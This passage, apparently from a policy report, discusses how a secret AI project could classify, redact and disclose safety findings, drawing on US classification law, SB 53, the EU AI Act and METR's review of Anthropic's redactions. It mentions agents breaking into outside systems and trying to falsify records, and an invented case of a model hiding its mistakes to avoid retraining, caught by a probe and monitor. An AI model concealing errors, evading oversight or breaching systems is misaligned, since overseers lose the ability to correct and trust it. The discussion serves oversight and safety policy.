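Computer security researchers follow a similar order when they warn a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder usually sets a deadline so that the maker cannot ignore the problem. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. After its agents found flaws in the internal service, OpenAI followed the same basic procedure, reporting them to JFrog, the software's maker, and helping to test the repairs.

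A government project could not report most classified flaws to a product's maker if the maker's staff lacked clearances, because the executive order on classification allows emergency disclosure to people without clearances only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The project could instead treat flaws in other organizations' products as controlled unclassified information, which staff can share with the maker but not with the public.

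The government might also want to keep a flaw for its own use. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a policy the White House published in 2017, a group of agencies decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw or use it for intelligence, law enforcement or military purposes. The policy favors disclosure unless there is an overriding reason against it. A project whose agents found flaws by accident could send this group a steady supply of them, and the makers would have to wait while it decided. A guide could shorten the wait by requiring immediate notice to the maker whenever the project's own agents had used a flaw against somebody else.

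The procedure is less suited to flaws that several developers' AI models share. Each developer would have to retrain its own model, and a 90-day deadline might pass before any of them had a reliable fix.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the office includes the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to include transcripts or describe the weakness or the repair. These reports are exempt from public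 records requests, so other developers would learn only what the office put in its anonymized annual summaries.

The definition is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify because agents tried to falsify records, but the Medicare breach probably would not.

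The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, a provider that learns its model was involved in an incident has two days to file a first report for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code also asks for the chain of events, the cause and the steps taken in response, which makes its reports more useful for preventing a repeat. If the five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about August 17, but to the AI Office rather than to the Australian agency with the faulty portal.

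California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act probably would not apply to a secret US government project. States generally cannot regulate federal operations, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A private contractor might still count as a developer, but federal secrecy rules would probably prevail over a state's demand for classified details. The EU Act covers models that providers place on the European market, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, but it would also have difficulty enforcing this duty against another government.

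A 2014 law requires federal agencies to tell Congress about a major information security incident within seven days. Congress wrote that law mainly with attacks on agencies' own systems in mind, so it may not cover harm that a project's agents do to somebody else. The guide would therefore need its own deadlines for notifying people, perhaps in the remarks column.

### Sample entries

The entries and deadlines below are invented. Details of training remain under entries 4d and 4e.

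| Element | Status | Reason | Expiry event | Who learns of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5a. The fact that an incident happened, its dates, the parties affected and what the system did in general terms | Unclassified | None: affected parties can protect themselves and other developers can check their logs | Not applicable | Affected parties within 48 hours; the public within 15 days |
| 5b. The cause and the repair in general terms, including staff decisions and missed alerts | Unclassified | None: other developers can avoid the same mistakes | Not applicable | The public, as soon as staff establish each part |
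| 5c. A weakness in another organization's product or website | Controlled unclassified information | Not classified, but attackers could use it before a repair is ready | The organization releases a repair, or 90 days after it receives notice, whichever is sooner | The organization, within 48 hours |
| 5d. A weakness in the project's own containment or monitoring | Secret | 1.4(g): an attacker or a model could use it | Staff repair the weakness and test the repair, or one year after they discover it, whichever is sooner | Cleared staff at once; other developers receive a general warning under 5b |
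| 5e. Complete transcripts of the incident | Secret | 1.4(g): they contain working attack steps and show what the model can do | The project retires the model, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner | Cleared outside investigators, within 14 days |

Under 5c, the project would have told Services Australia about the Medicare portal by August 14, even if staff were still working out why the agent broke in. Under 5b, it would have had to publish the decision of June 27 as soon as investigators established it. An official who objected that the decision revealed a gap in monitoring could use 5d to withhold the details of the gap, but not the fact that staff had seen a warning.

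## Splitting and redacting mixed documents

One paragraph of an incident report might describe both a missed alert, which officials would release under entry 5b, and the gap in monitoring behind it, which they would keep secret under 5d. Most alignment reports from a secret project would similarly combine a finding that other developers need with details that a rival or an attacker could use. To release a mixed report, officials have to divide it and then check that readers cannot work out the missing parts from the rest.

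### Association and compilation

Several harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations describe two cases of what they call association. In the first, two or more different unclassified facts, "combined in a specific way", result in a classified statement. In the second, a combination that includes classified facts needs a higher classification level or a more restrictive category than the facts do separately.

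Suppose an AI project's newsletter mentions that staff trained its largest model for 90 days, and an unclassified budget document says that the training used all 100,000 chips at one site. The manufacturer advertises a speed of 10¹⁵ calculations per second for each chip, and outside engineers estimate that training reaches about 40 percent of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a rival can calculate:

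100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ calculations

That is the total that entry 1b classifies as Secret.

Compilation involves many pieces of information, often similar, whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classification. For example, staff might keep a list of the 60 published papers, out of thousands, whose methods improved the project's models. Anyone can read the papers, but the list would save a rival the work of testing the other methods.

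Under the nuclear rules, a derivative classifier can classify a document by association, but can classify one by compilation only if a guide topic covers it. Staff who portion-mark a document containing an association give each associated portion the level of the combination, but they never portion-mark a document classified by compilation. So a researcher with a clearance who received the list of 60 papers would see a Secret mark on the whole list, with no indication of whether she could mention any single paper on it.

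Section 6.6 of DoD's guide-writing manual uses the word "compilation" for both situations. The original classification authority has to decide when a compilation is classified and write the decision into the guide, clearly enough that users know what is classified, at what level and for how long. DoD also tells authorities not to classify data merely because a lot of it is in one place, unless they can describe the damage. The parts must reveal something together that they do not reveal separately.

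The list of 60 papers would meet DoD's test for classification, because the selection shows which methods worked. A collection of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from public websites probably would not, since it would save an attacker time without revealing anything new. Under wording like the nuclear rules', the collection's completeness might be enough to justify classifying it. An AI project would come under Executive Order 13526, which has the same narrower test as DoD.

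ISOO's *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010), a booklet for people who mark documents under the order, also differs from the nuclear rules on marking. Each paragraph keeps its own mark, with a note on which combinations are classified. In one example, the weight and height of "widget A" are unclassified separately but Secret together.

ISOO's method makes it easier to reuse the unclassified paragraphs, but if the length of the training run and the number of chips are both marked unclassified, one office can publish the first figure in March and another can publish the second in June without either releasing a paragraph marked Secret. It would be safer for the guide to classify one of the two facts on its own, preferably the one that matters less for safety. Once the other fact is public, officials can easily describe the damage from releasing the classified one.

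### Five ways to divide a document

The best method is to write the open version first, using only information that the guide leaves unclassified. The author can then build a complete argument for readers without clearances, and can repeat the experiment on a public model so they can check it. DoD's "Unclassified" statements help her judge what she can say about each secret subject. The National Nuclear Security Administration took a similar approach with its list of risk indicators for Anthropic. Readers of an open version cannot see what the author left out, so she should tell them if a classified version exists.

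If the secret details are too important to leave out of the record, the author can move them to a classified addendum. The nuclear rules recommend one when it is important to give the public as much information as possible, or when it would make a document easier to handle. Outsiders can follow the argument and use the finding, but they have to trust any result that depends on the addendum. An assessor with a clearance can check both parts.

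Portion marking is less work because staff already have to mark the portions of nearly every classified document. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, charts, tables and bullet points also count. Reviewers can release the unclassified portions, but the author wrote them for people who could also read the classified ones, so outsiders may get a conclusion without its evidence.

Tables are especially awkward to mark. ISOO accepts that nobody can mark every cell of a spreadsheet, so it asks for marks on the row or column headings. If the headings are unmarked, users must assume that everything in the spreadsheet has the same classification level as the file. An evaluator who put a model's honesty results next to its exact capability scores and forgot to mark the columns could therefore make the honesty results Secret.

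Staff can also replace an exact value with a range, which still shows readers roughly how large an effect is. But the range doesn't protect the exact value if readers can work it out from another number. For example, if a report says that a model misbehaved in "10 to 20" of 200 tasks and elsewhere gives the rate as 7 percent, readers can calculate that the number was 14.

Blacking out text should be the last resort. Readers often cannot tell whether the missing text affects the conclusion, and the length of a gap may show whether it hides a name or a whole explanation. Careless staff may also leave the hidden words in the electronic file. In January 2019, reporters recovered blacked-out passages by copying and pasting them from a court filing by lawyers for Paul Manafort, a former presidential campaign chairman.

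### A worked report

In this invented example, a researcher at the project finds that a model hides its mistakes when it expects that reporting them would lead to retraining. She writes an urgent internal report with eight short portions. The reasons refer to the sample entries in earlier sections.

| Portion as written | Mark | Reason | Released text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A project model conceals errors to avoid retraining (title) | Unclassified | 2d: a description of misbehavior | Unchanged |
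| 2. In simulated office tasks, the model hid 14 percent of its mistakes after reading a memo that said staff would retrain error-prone models. Without the memo, it hid 2 percent. | Unclassified | 2d: how often the misbehavior happens | Unchanged |
| 3. A probe can detect the hidden mistakes. On a public model, the same method caught 87 percent of them. | Unclassified | 2a: staff reproduced the method on a public model | Unchanged |
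| 4. The probe's 16,384 weights are in Annex A. | Secret | 2c: the number of weights is the model's width | "The probe for the project's model is in a classified addendum." |
| 5. The behavior began after training on 40,000 programming tasks in which the grading program took off points for every error the model reported. | Secret | 4d: training data and grading code | "Staff do not penalize a model for reporting its own errors." |
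| 6. Staff retrained the model for 15 days on 12,000 chips. | Secret | 4e: the computing power used in training | "Staff retrained the model for 15 days." |
| 7. The retrained model hid 3 percent of its mistakes after reading the memo. The computing cost $8.64 million. | Unclassified | 2d covers the result, and no entry covers the cost | Unchanged |
| 8. The monitor now stops a task when the probe's score passes 0.83. | Secret | 2e: the threshold of a working monitor | "The project monitors its models for signs of deception." |

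The researcher moves the original versions of portions 4, 5, 6 and 8 to a classified addendum and puts their replacements in the main text. The replacement for portion 5 is the hardest to write. Other developers would want to know that the penalty caused the concealment, but the original sentence also describes the project's training tasks and grading program. Under entry 4b, she can state the rule that staff now follow. Readers will probably guess why the project adopted the rule, and they can test their guess on a public model.

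Her redaction of the number of chips fails, however. Suppose the government publishes the price it pays for computing, $2 for each hour on one chip. A rival can combine that price with the cost in portion 7 and the 15 days in the new version of portion 6:

- $8,640,000 ÷ $2 = 4,320,000 chip-hours
- 15 days × 24 = 360 hours
- 4,320,000 ÷ 360 = 12,000 chips

A reviewer could easily miss this because the cost is in an unclassified portion and the price is not in the report. Deleting the 15 days would not solve the problem, because the cost and the price alone give the total of 4.32 million chip-hours, the computing power that 4e protects.

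The researcher could instead say that the retraining cost between $1 million and $10 million. A rival would then learn only that the project used between 500,000 and 5 million chip-hours, or roughly 1,400 to 13,900 chips for 15 days. Other developers would still learn that a large company could afford the repair. Officials would have to decide whether a tenfold range was wide enough. If it was, they should add an entry to the guide that classifies any more precise figure for computing cost, so that the next author does not make the same mistake.

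With the final version, another developer can use most of the finding. It can show its own model a similar memo, train a probe and stop penalizing reports of errors. It cannot check the 14 percent figure, because nobody outside the project has the model. It also cannot tell whether the retraining worked because of the new rule, the 15 days of extra training or something else in the addendum.

### Weights, probes and datasets

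Reviewers cannot remove information from a model's weights the way they remove a sentence from a report, because no particular group of weights reliably holds one fact or skill. Deleting some of the weights may damage unrelated abilities and still leave the secret in place. Researchers have developed ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have often restored it with a small amount of further training.

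The project could withhold its own model and release a model organism, which is a model researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular fault. For example, staff could train a public model to hide its mistakes and publish it with the probe that detects them. Outsiders could then test the detection method, improve it or show that it fails.

A model organism may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident. METR's reviewers were not surprised that auditors had found the faults in earlier model organisms, because the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). They thought those successes were little evidence of whether auditors would notice rarer or more sophisticated misbehavior. The project should therefore report how well the probe worked on its own model, at least as a range.

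A trained probe is also hard to split. Staff could pad it with meaningless weights to hide the model's true width, but outsiders still couldn't use it without the model it was built for. The training examples, the code and a working probe for a public model would help them more.

Staff could review each example in a dataset and release the harmless ones, but even a small release can reveal how they put the dataset together. If they published 100 examples chosen at random from a much larger set, a rival could usually estimate the share devoted to any subject to within 10 percentage points. Choosing the examples by hand would hide the proportions but might mislead researchers about what the data was like. The project could instead write new examples for release and state that they were not a sample of the dataset.

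If outsiders needed to test a method on the real data or model, the project could run it for them and return the score as a range. Staff would have to limit the number of tests, because someone who repeatedly resubmitted a method with small changes could use the scores to learn about the data.

### The H5N1 papers

Reviewers of biological research faced a similar problem in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to predict how flu will behave in people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier's team had submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

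The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to review both papers. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It thought the possible harm from full publication was greater than the benefit. In December 2011 the government passed this nonbinding advice to the researchers and the journals.

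Redacting the papers required a way to send the missing details to flu researchers and health officials around the world. Experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 could not find a practical way to do this quickly, and they favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta the previous September, so they were no longer fully secret.

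The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March 2012. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority did not think the revised papers would immediately enable anyone to endanger public health or national security. The board had also seen new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous viruses, and it wanted to protect the international sharing of flu research. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

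The mutations were useful both to someone who wanted to make the virus and to a laboratory checking samples from sick birds. Details of a model's deceptive behavior could pose the same problem, so before redacting them, an AI project should set up a way to share them with other developers. Otherwise the redaction may mainly keep the details from people who could act on them. The 12 to 6 vote also suggests that a guide will not make reviewers agree about a difficult paper, even if they have all read the same text.

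### Outside review of Anthropic's redactions

Outsiders reading a redacted report usually have to take the publisher's word that the cuts were reasonable. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) by giving METR both the full and redacted versions and asking it to comment publicly on the cuts. The report examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible.

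Anthropic's cuts were fairly small and covered how it filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether those reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

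METR concluded that the cuts were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Readers could therefore tell that the company had not quietly changed other parts of the text. METR thought publishing the missing details would have done little for safety or transparency, and in some cases might have done harm.

Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment of the report's claims. It included an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the estimate, but recommended that Anthropic summarize the missing material in the public version. Anthropic added a statement that it had shared an estimate with METR. Readers therefore know that the estimate exists and that METR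 saw it, but neither they nor METR could verify it.

A project should let government assessors ask questions and interview staff, as well as compare the full text with the redacted one. METR had access to the unredacted text, but it also asked Anthropic how far training might have pushed the models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic first said that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. An assessor who could only compare the two texts would probably have missed this. METR managed to interview only one employee before it published its review.

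METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a similar report on a newer model. Anthropic made five redactions and gave the reason for each in a footnote. It attributed one to "public safety reasons", but METR thought it should also have mentioned operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have released part of one redacted passage with little downside.

METR had to reword one minor criticism in its own review because the original revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its models. An assessor can disclose a secret by explaining why a redaction matters, so officials would need to check the assessor's report for associations too. That check would give them a chance to suppress criticism. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the 2026 review, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

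California's SB 53 now requires AI developers to explain their redactions. Developers must publish transparency reports on new frontier models, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also permits redactions needed to comply with other federal or state laws. In the published version, a developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

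The duty to describe each cut would be worth copying in a guide for a secret AI project. In the worked report, the project could write "model dimensions, entry 2c" where it had removed the number of weights. Readers would know what kind of fact was missing and could judge whether the conclusion depended on it. But SB 53 does not require an outsider to compare the redacted and full versions, so readers have to trust the developer's description unless the developer arranges a review like METR's.

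### Software that suggests markings

The Pentagon's pilot of AI tools for classification raises the possibility that software could do some of this work. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton tested how well language models could identify the original classification levels of declassified government documents. The best-performing model, DeBERTa, missed nearly 30 percent of the Top Secret documents.

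DeBERTa's macro F1 score was 0.75 out of 1. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of documents given a label that belong under it, and a macro score averages the F1 scores for all the labels. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had limited training data and that the people who originally marked the documents may have made mistakes. They suggest giving future systems the official classification guidance.

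An error rate this high would be unacceptable if software released documents without human review. The test was also easier in one respect than splitting a report on AI, because the software only had to choose a classification level for each document, whereas a reviewer of a mixed document has to find the secret sentences, rewrite them and look for associations with facts published elsewhere.

Human review may not catch the software's errors. In a study at Sandia National Laboratories, 14 participants classified short excerpts about a weapon system (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*). Correct suggestions from software made them more accurate than without help. But when the software wrongly labeled a classified excerpt unclassified and highlighted words to explain its decision, their accuracy fell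 25 percent below its usual level.

Wrong suggestions without an explanation did not cause a significant drop. Those suggestions came from a different kind of software, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. In a second experiment, with seven participants and full-length documents, correct suggestions reduced the time needed for classified documents by 42 percent. Stites and colleagues also found that participants were more confident when they wrongly accepted an "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. A project could reduce the risk of reviewers accepting wrong suggestions by having them record their own decision before they see the software's.

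The project would also have to control where the software ran. In a notice of March 30, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to other environments without the necessary approval. A researcher who pasted a paragraph into a public chatbot to check whether it was classified would break the rule if it was. In the notice, ISOO does not say whether an AI system may decide how to mark a document.

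Software might be more useful for attacking a redaction than for making one. Staff could give an AI system the proposed release and a collection of public documents, and ask it to work out the missing values. In the worked report, it might calculate the number of chip-hours from the cost and the published price. The proposed release could still contain secrets, so staff would have to copy the public documents onto an approved system instead of letting the software search the internet. They should also avoid using the model that the report is about, because a model that hides its mistakes might also hide a flaw in the redaction.

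## Doubtful cases, wrong decisions and expiry dates

Reviewers in an AI project will sometimes disagree about a document, as the biosecurity board did over Fouchier's paper, and someone will still have to choose its classification. The guide therefore needs a default for doubtful items, a way to correct wrong decisions, and dates or events that end the secrecy.

### Two defaults

Under Executive Order 13526, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. DoD's manual contains the same rule, and a similar one binds the director who decides on nuclear information. If the doubt is about the level of classification, the order requires the lower level, so an official who cannot choose between Secret and Top Secret must choose Secret. The doubt rule creates no right that a court could enforce, so an outside laboratory could not sue over it.

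Presidents have changed this default several times, as *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009) recounts. In 1982, Ronald Reagan ordered officials to classify in questionable cases and to choose the higher level. Bill Clinton reversed both rules in 1995 for cases of "significant" doubt, though his order did not define the term. George W. Bush removed both of Clinton's provisions in 2003, and Barack Obama restored them in 2009. A future president could change the default for an AI project without asking Congress.

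Both systems protect new information while officials decide whether to classify it. A contractor's finding stays protected during the agency's 30 days. In the nuclear field, staff must treat new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data as at least Secret. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the director 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information and 90 days from receipt to rule on anything new. If he still has significant doubt, he cannot classify it. But the information stays protected until he rules, even if he misses the deadline, so an overdue decision has the same effect as classification.

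The main argument for releasing doubtful items in an AI project is that nearly everything would be doubtful at first. Reviewers who withheld every finding they were unsure about would withhold most alignment research, and outside developers would not know what they were missing. The argument for withholding doubtful items is that reviewers would have little practice at predicting how people will use a finding, which the work on induction heads shows is difficult, and they could not take back a published training method.

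### A threshold for withholding

The choice between these defaults depends on how likely an item is to be harmful and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the item is harmful, L the cost of releasing a harmful item, and B the cost of withholding a harmless one. (L is a total cost here, not the months of lead in the earlier release inequality.) The expected costs are:

- release: p × L
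- withhold: (1 − p) × B

Officials should withhold the item when releasing it has the higher expected cost:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

Moving both terms that contain p to the left gives p × (B + L) > B, so the threshold is:

p > B / (B + L)

The table applies this to two invented cases. If B is 2 and L is 10, the threshold is 2/12, or one-sixth. If both are 10, it is one-half.

| Probability of harm (p) | B = 2, L = 10: cost of releasing / withholding | Choice | B = 10, L = 10: cost of releasing / withholding | Choice |
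|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 / 1.8 | Release | 1.0 / 9.0 | Release |
| 0.2 | 2.0 / 1.6 | Withhold | 2.0 / 8.0 | Release |
| 0.4 | 4.0 / 1.2 | Withhold | 4.0 / 6.0 | Release |
| 0.6 | 6.0 / 0.8 | Withhold | 6.0 / 4.0 | Withhold |

An official who withholds doubtful items assumes that a harmful release is much worse than needless secrecy, while one who releases them assumes that the two mistakes are about equally bad or that needless secrecy is worse. Suppose an official releases doubtful items and counts a one-in-four chance that secrecy is unnecessary as significant doubt. He will classify an item only if he is more than 75 percent sure that it is harmful, which makes sense only if needless secrecy is three times as bad as a harmful release.

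One default is therefore unlikely to suit the whole guide. For a description of misbehavior, B may be larger than L, because other developers can look for the same problem and rivals learn little from it. For training data, L is probably much larger than B. The guide could set a different default for each group of entries.

The calculation treats an item as either harmful or harmless, but a mixed item can do harm and also has a safety benefit, which reviewers would have to subtract from L. They would also have to estimate p without a track record. They could build one by recording p for every doubtful item and later checking how many of the released items caused harm.

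The threshold may also conflict with the law. If B is 2, L is 10 and p is 0.3, officials should withhold an item that has a 70 percent chance of being harmless, which looks like significant doubt. However, the order refers to doubt about "the need to classify", and an official could be certain that a 30 percent chance of grave harm creates that need. The order's basic test, that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause damage, does not require certainty either. The drafters should choose one reading and write it into the guide, because the second would let officials classify almost any finding whose possible harm was large enough.

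Officials can also wait for more evidence. Suppose the loss from withholding a harmless item, 2, builds up evenly over 20 months, or 0.1 a month. If p is exactly one-sixth, releasing the item and withholding it permanently each have an expected loss of about 1.67. A temporary hold has an expected loss of only about 0.08 for 30 days or 0.25 for 90 days. It is by far the best choice if reviewers can settle the question in that time, but if they learn nothing, they have only delayed the decision. The guide should therefore allow a hold only when the reviewer can name a test that might resolve the doubt, such as repeating the method on a public model.

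### Evidence of over-classification

People who have studied the classification system mostly agree that officials keep too much secret, but they have little data. In 1985 a Defense Department commission led by the retired general Richard Stilwell concluded that "too much information appears to be classified", much of it at too high a level. According to Kosar, the commission found no verifiable figures for how much classified material the department and its contractors produced each year.

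At a House hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a deputy undersecretary of defense, suggested that about half of classified information might not need to be classified. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, thought the share was higher. Both answered from experience and had not reviewed a random sample of documents.

The government has spent much less on removing secrecy than on maintaining it. Congress's auditors identified more than $350 million in direct costs of the classification system for 1992, of which $6 million, or less than 2 percent, went to declassification. These figures help explain why documents stay secret too long, but they do not show how many documents should never have been classified. Lauren Harper called over-classification "rampant" under both parties in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September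 2026), but she was arguing for reform and did not offer a new measurement.

Reviewers' incentives may explain part of the problem. If a reviewer clears a paper and a rival uses it, investigators can trace the decision to her. If she withholds a harmless paper, few people outside the project will know it existed. Suppose a harmful release counts as 10 for her, as it does for the public, but needless secrecy counts as only 0.1. Her threshold for withholding a paper is then 0.1/10.1, or about a 1 percent chance of harm, while the public's is one-sixth, so she could withhold far too much without any bad intention.

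Officials have a few ways to counter this. The nuclear rules allow penalties for negligent misclassification, which in principle includes marking harmless information secret. Agencies must also review a sample of their nuclear classification decisions and evaluate the performance of federal employees who classify a lot of this material.

An AI project could ask a panel of cleared outsiders to review a random sample of withheld papers and publish the share that the panel would have released. If the panel would have released 20 of 50 papers, the estimate would be 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This estimate would be rough, but better grounded than those from the 2004 hearing.

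### Formal challenges

A person with authorized access to information can formally challenge its classification. Agencies have to encourage these challenges and protect challengers from retaliation. The challenge must be in writing, but the person can simply ask why the information has a particular classification level. A researcher can also argue that unclassified information should be secret.

The National Archives' *Classification Challenges* sets out the time limits. The agency must reply in writing within 60 days, or explain that it needs longer and give a date. If it has not replied within 120 days, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies. If the agency refuses the challenge, the challenger must first appeal within the agency, which has another 90 days to respond. A researcher who was refused on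 day 60 and appealed the same day might therefore have to wait until day 150 to go to the panel.

The information stays classified throughout. A majority of the panel members present can overrule the agency, which then has 60 days to ask the President to reverse the decision. Agencies do not have to consider a challenge to information already challenged within the previous two years. This rule saves work when the facts are stable, but an AI method could become common knowledge in that time.

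The procedure does not cover documents that a nondisclosure agreement requires employees to submit for review before publication. This gap would matter to alignment researchers, because a researcher whose draft paper was refused could not formally challenge the decision. She might still challenge the guide entry behind it, or the marking on an internal report that contained the same finding.

The appeals panel cannot rule on Restricted Data. Someone challenging the classification of nuclear information can appeal to the Department of Energy if the agency has not answered within 180 days. If Congress created a similar category for AI, it would have to decide whether researchers could appeal to anyone outside the agency that ran the project.

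Outsiders cannot bring challenges, but they can ask an agency to review a classified document for release. If the agency refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to the panel, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions*. If the agency does not decide, they may have to wait a year before going to the panel, according to a notice summarized in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*. Another developer would also have to know enough about the document to ask for it.

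### Secrecy periods and the open-weight lag

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that these models were about four months behind the best models. The table compares that lag with the government's usual time limits.

| Period | Length | Number of four-month lags |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's decision on a contractor's new information | 30 days | About one-quarter |
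| Agency's first reply to a challenge | 60 days | About one-half |
| Ruling on new nuclear information | 90 days | About three-quarters |
| Wait before taking an unanswered challenge to the panel | 120 days | About 1 |
| Maximum time between reviews of a guide | 5 years | 15 |
| Usual classification period if no earlier date fits | 10 years | 30 |
| Maximum for most information | 25 years | 75 |

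The government has already had to shorten one review because of the speed of AI development. An earlier version of the June 2026 executive order would have given agencies 90 days with a new frontier model before its release, but the final order gave them 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change "a game changer" because developers could cooperate without delaying their models.

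Some secrets would need much shorter expiry dates if the four-month lag applied to the project. Suppose officials classified an exact test score because it showed how far ahead the project was. An open model might reach that score in four months. If the expiry date were five years away and no event ended the classification sooner, the score would stay secret for 56 months after the reason for classifying it had gone.

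The same calculation does not work for a training method, because another developer can reach the same overall capability in a different way, such as by using more computing power, collecting better data or training on a stronger model's answers. The project's method could still save a rival months of work even after an open model has matched the project's scores. Developers of open-weight models also often publish the weights without the full training recipe, so outsiders may be able to use a model without learning how to build it.

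A method can also become public before any open model catches up. A university group that cannot afford to train a frontier model might test the method in a small experiment and publish it. Epoch AI's estimate also compares models that outsiders can test. If the project kept its best model secret, open models could lag behind it by longer than the estimate.

An alignment method may remain useful long after keeping it secret has stopped protecting the project's lead. For example, an open model as capable as the project's could still deceive its users, and the people running it would need the project's method for detecting deception.

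### Events that end secrecy

DoD lets an original classification authority tie expiry to an "independently verifiable event", with a fallback date. For an AI project, each event should correspond to the damage that justified the secrecy. The events below are invented.

| Event | Best use | How staff could verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside developer independently publishes an equivalent method | Training methods and tools | Compare the published steps and results with the project's | A leak may look like an independent discovery |
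| An open-weight model matches the project's model on named tests | Exact capability scores | Run the same tests on both models | The match does not reveal the training method |
| A team without access to the secret reproduces the result from public sources, within a fixed time and computing budget | Methods that nobody has published | Run a version of the Smyth Report's rediscovery test | The team may be more or less skilled than rivals |
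| The project retires a model or repairs a weakness | Model artifacts, monitor settings and security flaws | Check the project's records | Officials can postpone the event |

Drafters have to specify that the publication must be independent, because a leak does not automatically declassify anything. After a leak, DoD requires the authority to review the classification at once and consider whether continued secrecy is realistic. The nuclear rules forbid people with access from commenting on whether suspected secrets in public sources are accurate. If an AI project copied that rule, its researchers could not correct a dangerous mistake in a leaked safety method. The guide should name an official who can quickly approve a correction.

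Declassifying a method can itself help rivals. If the project releases its version a week after a company publishes a similar method, rivals learn that the method works at frontier scale. Staff could reduce this effect by announcing declassifications in batches every four months, although urgent safety findings should not wait for the next batch.

Staff must also notice when an event happens. DoD suggests that an organization review 20 percent of its guides each year, so that it covers all of them in five years. An AI project whose guide has 120 entries could review 30 a month and cover them all every four months. DoD already requires an earlier review when a program changes significantly, so the project would not need new legal authority to review its guide more often.

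The backstop date can be short because an authority can extend the classification later, up to 25 years from the document's origin. If officials set one year for a training method, somebody must justify keeping it secret after that, whereas a 25-year date means somebody must argue for releasing it sooner, and the people who would benefit may not know it exists. Matter containing Restricted Data never becomes unclassified automatically, so an AI law modeled on the nuclear statute could eliminate automatic expiry.

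Authors can also extend secrecy by accident. A derivative classifier applies the longest period among the sources, so a report that combines a one-year finding with an answer from a biological weapons test under entry 3b would stay classified until 2051. The author should put the weapons answer in a separate document.

### Mistakes that officials cannot undo

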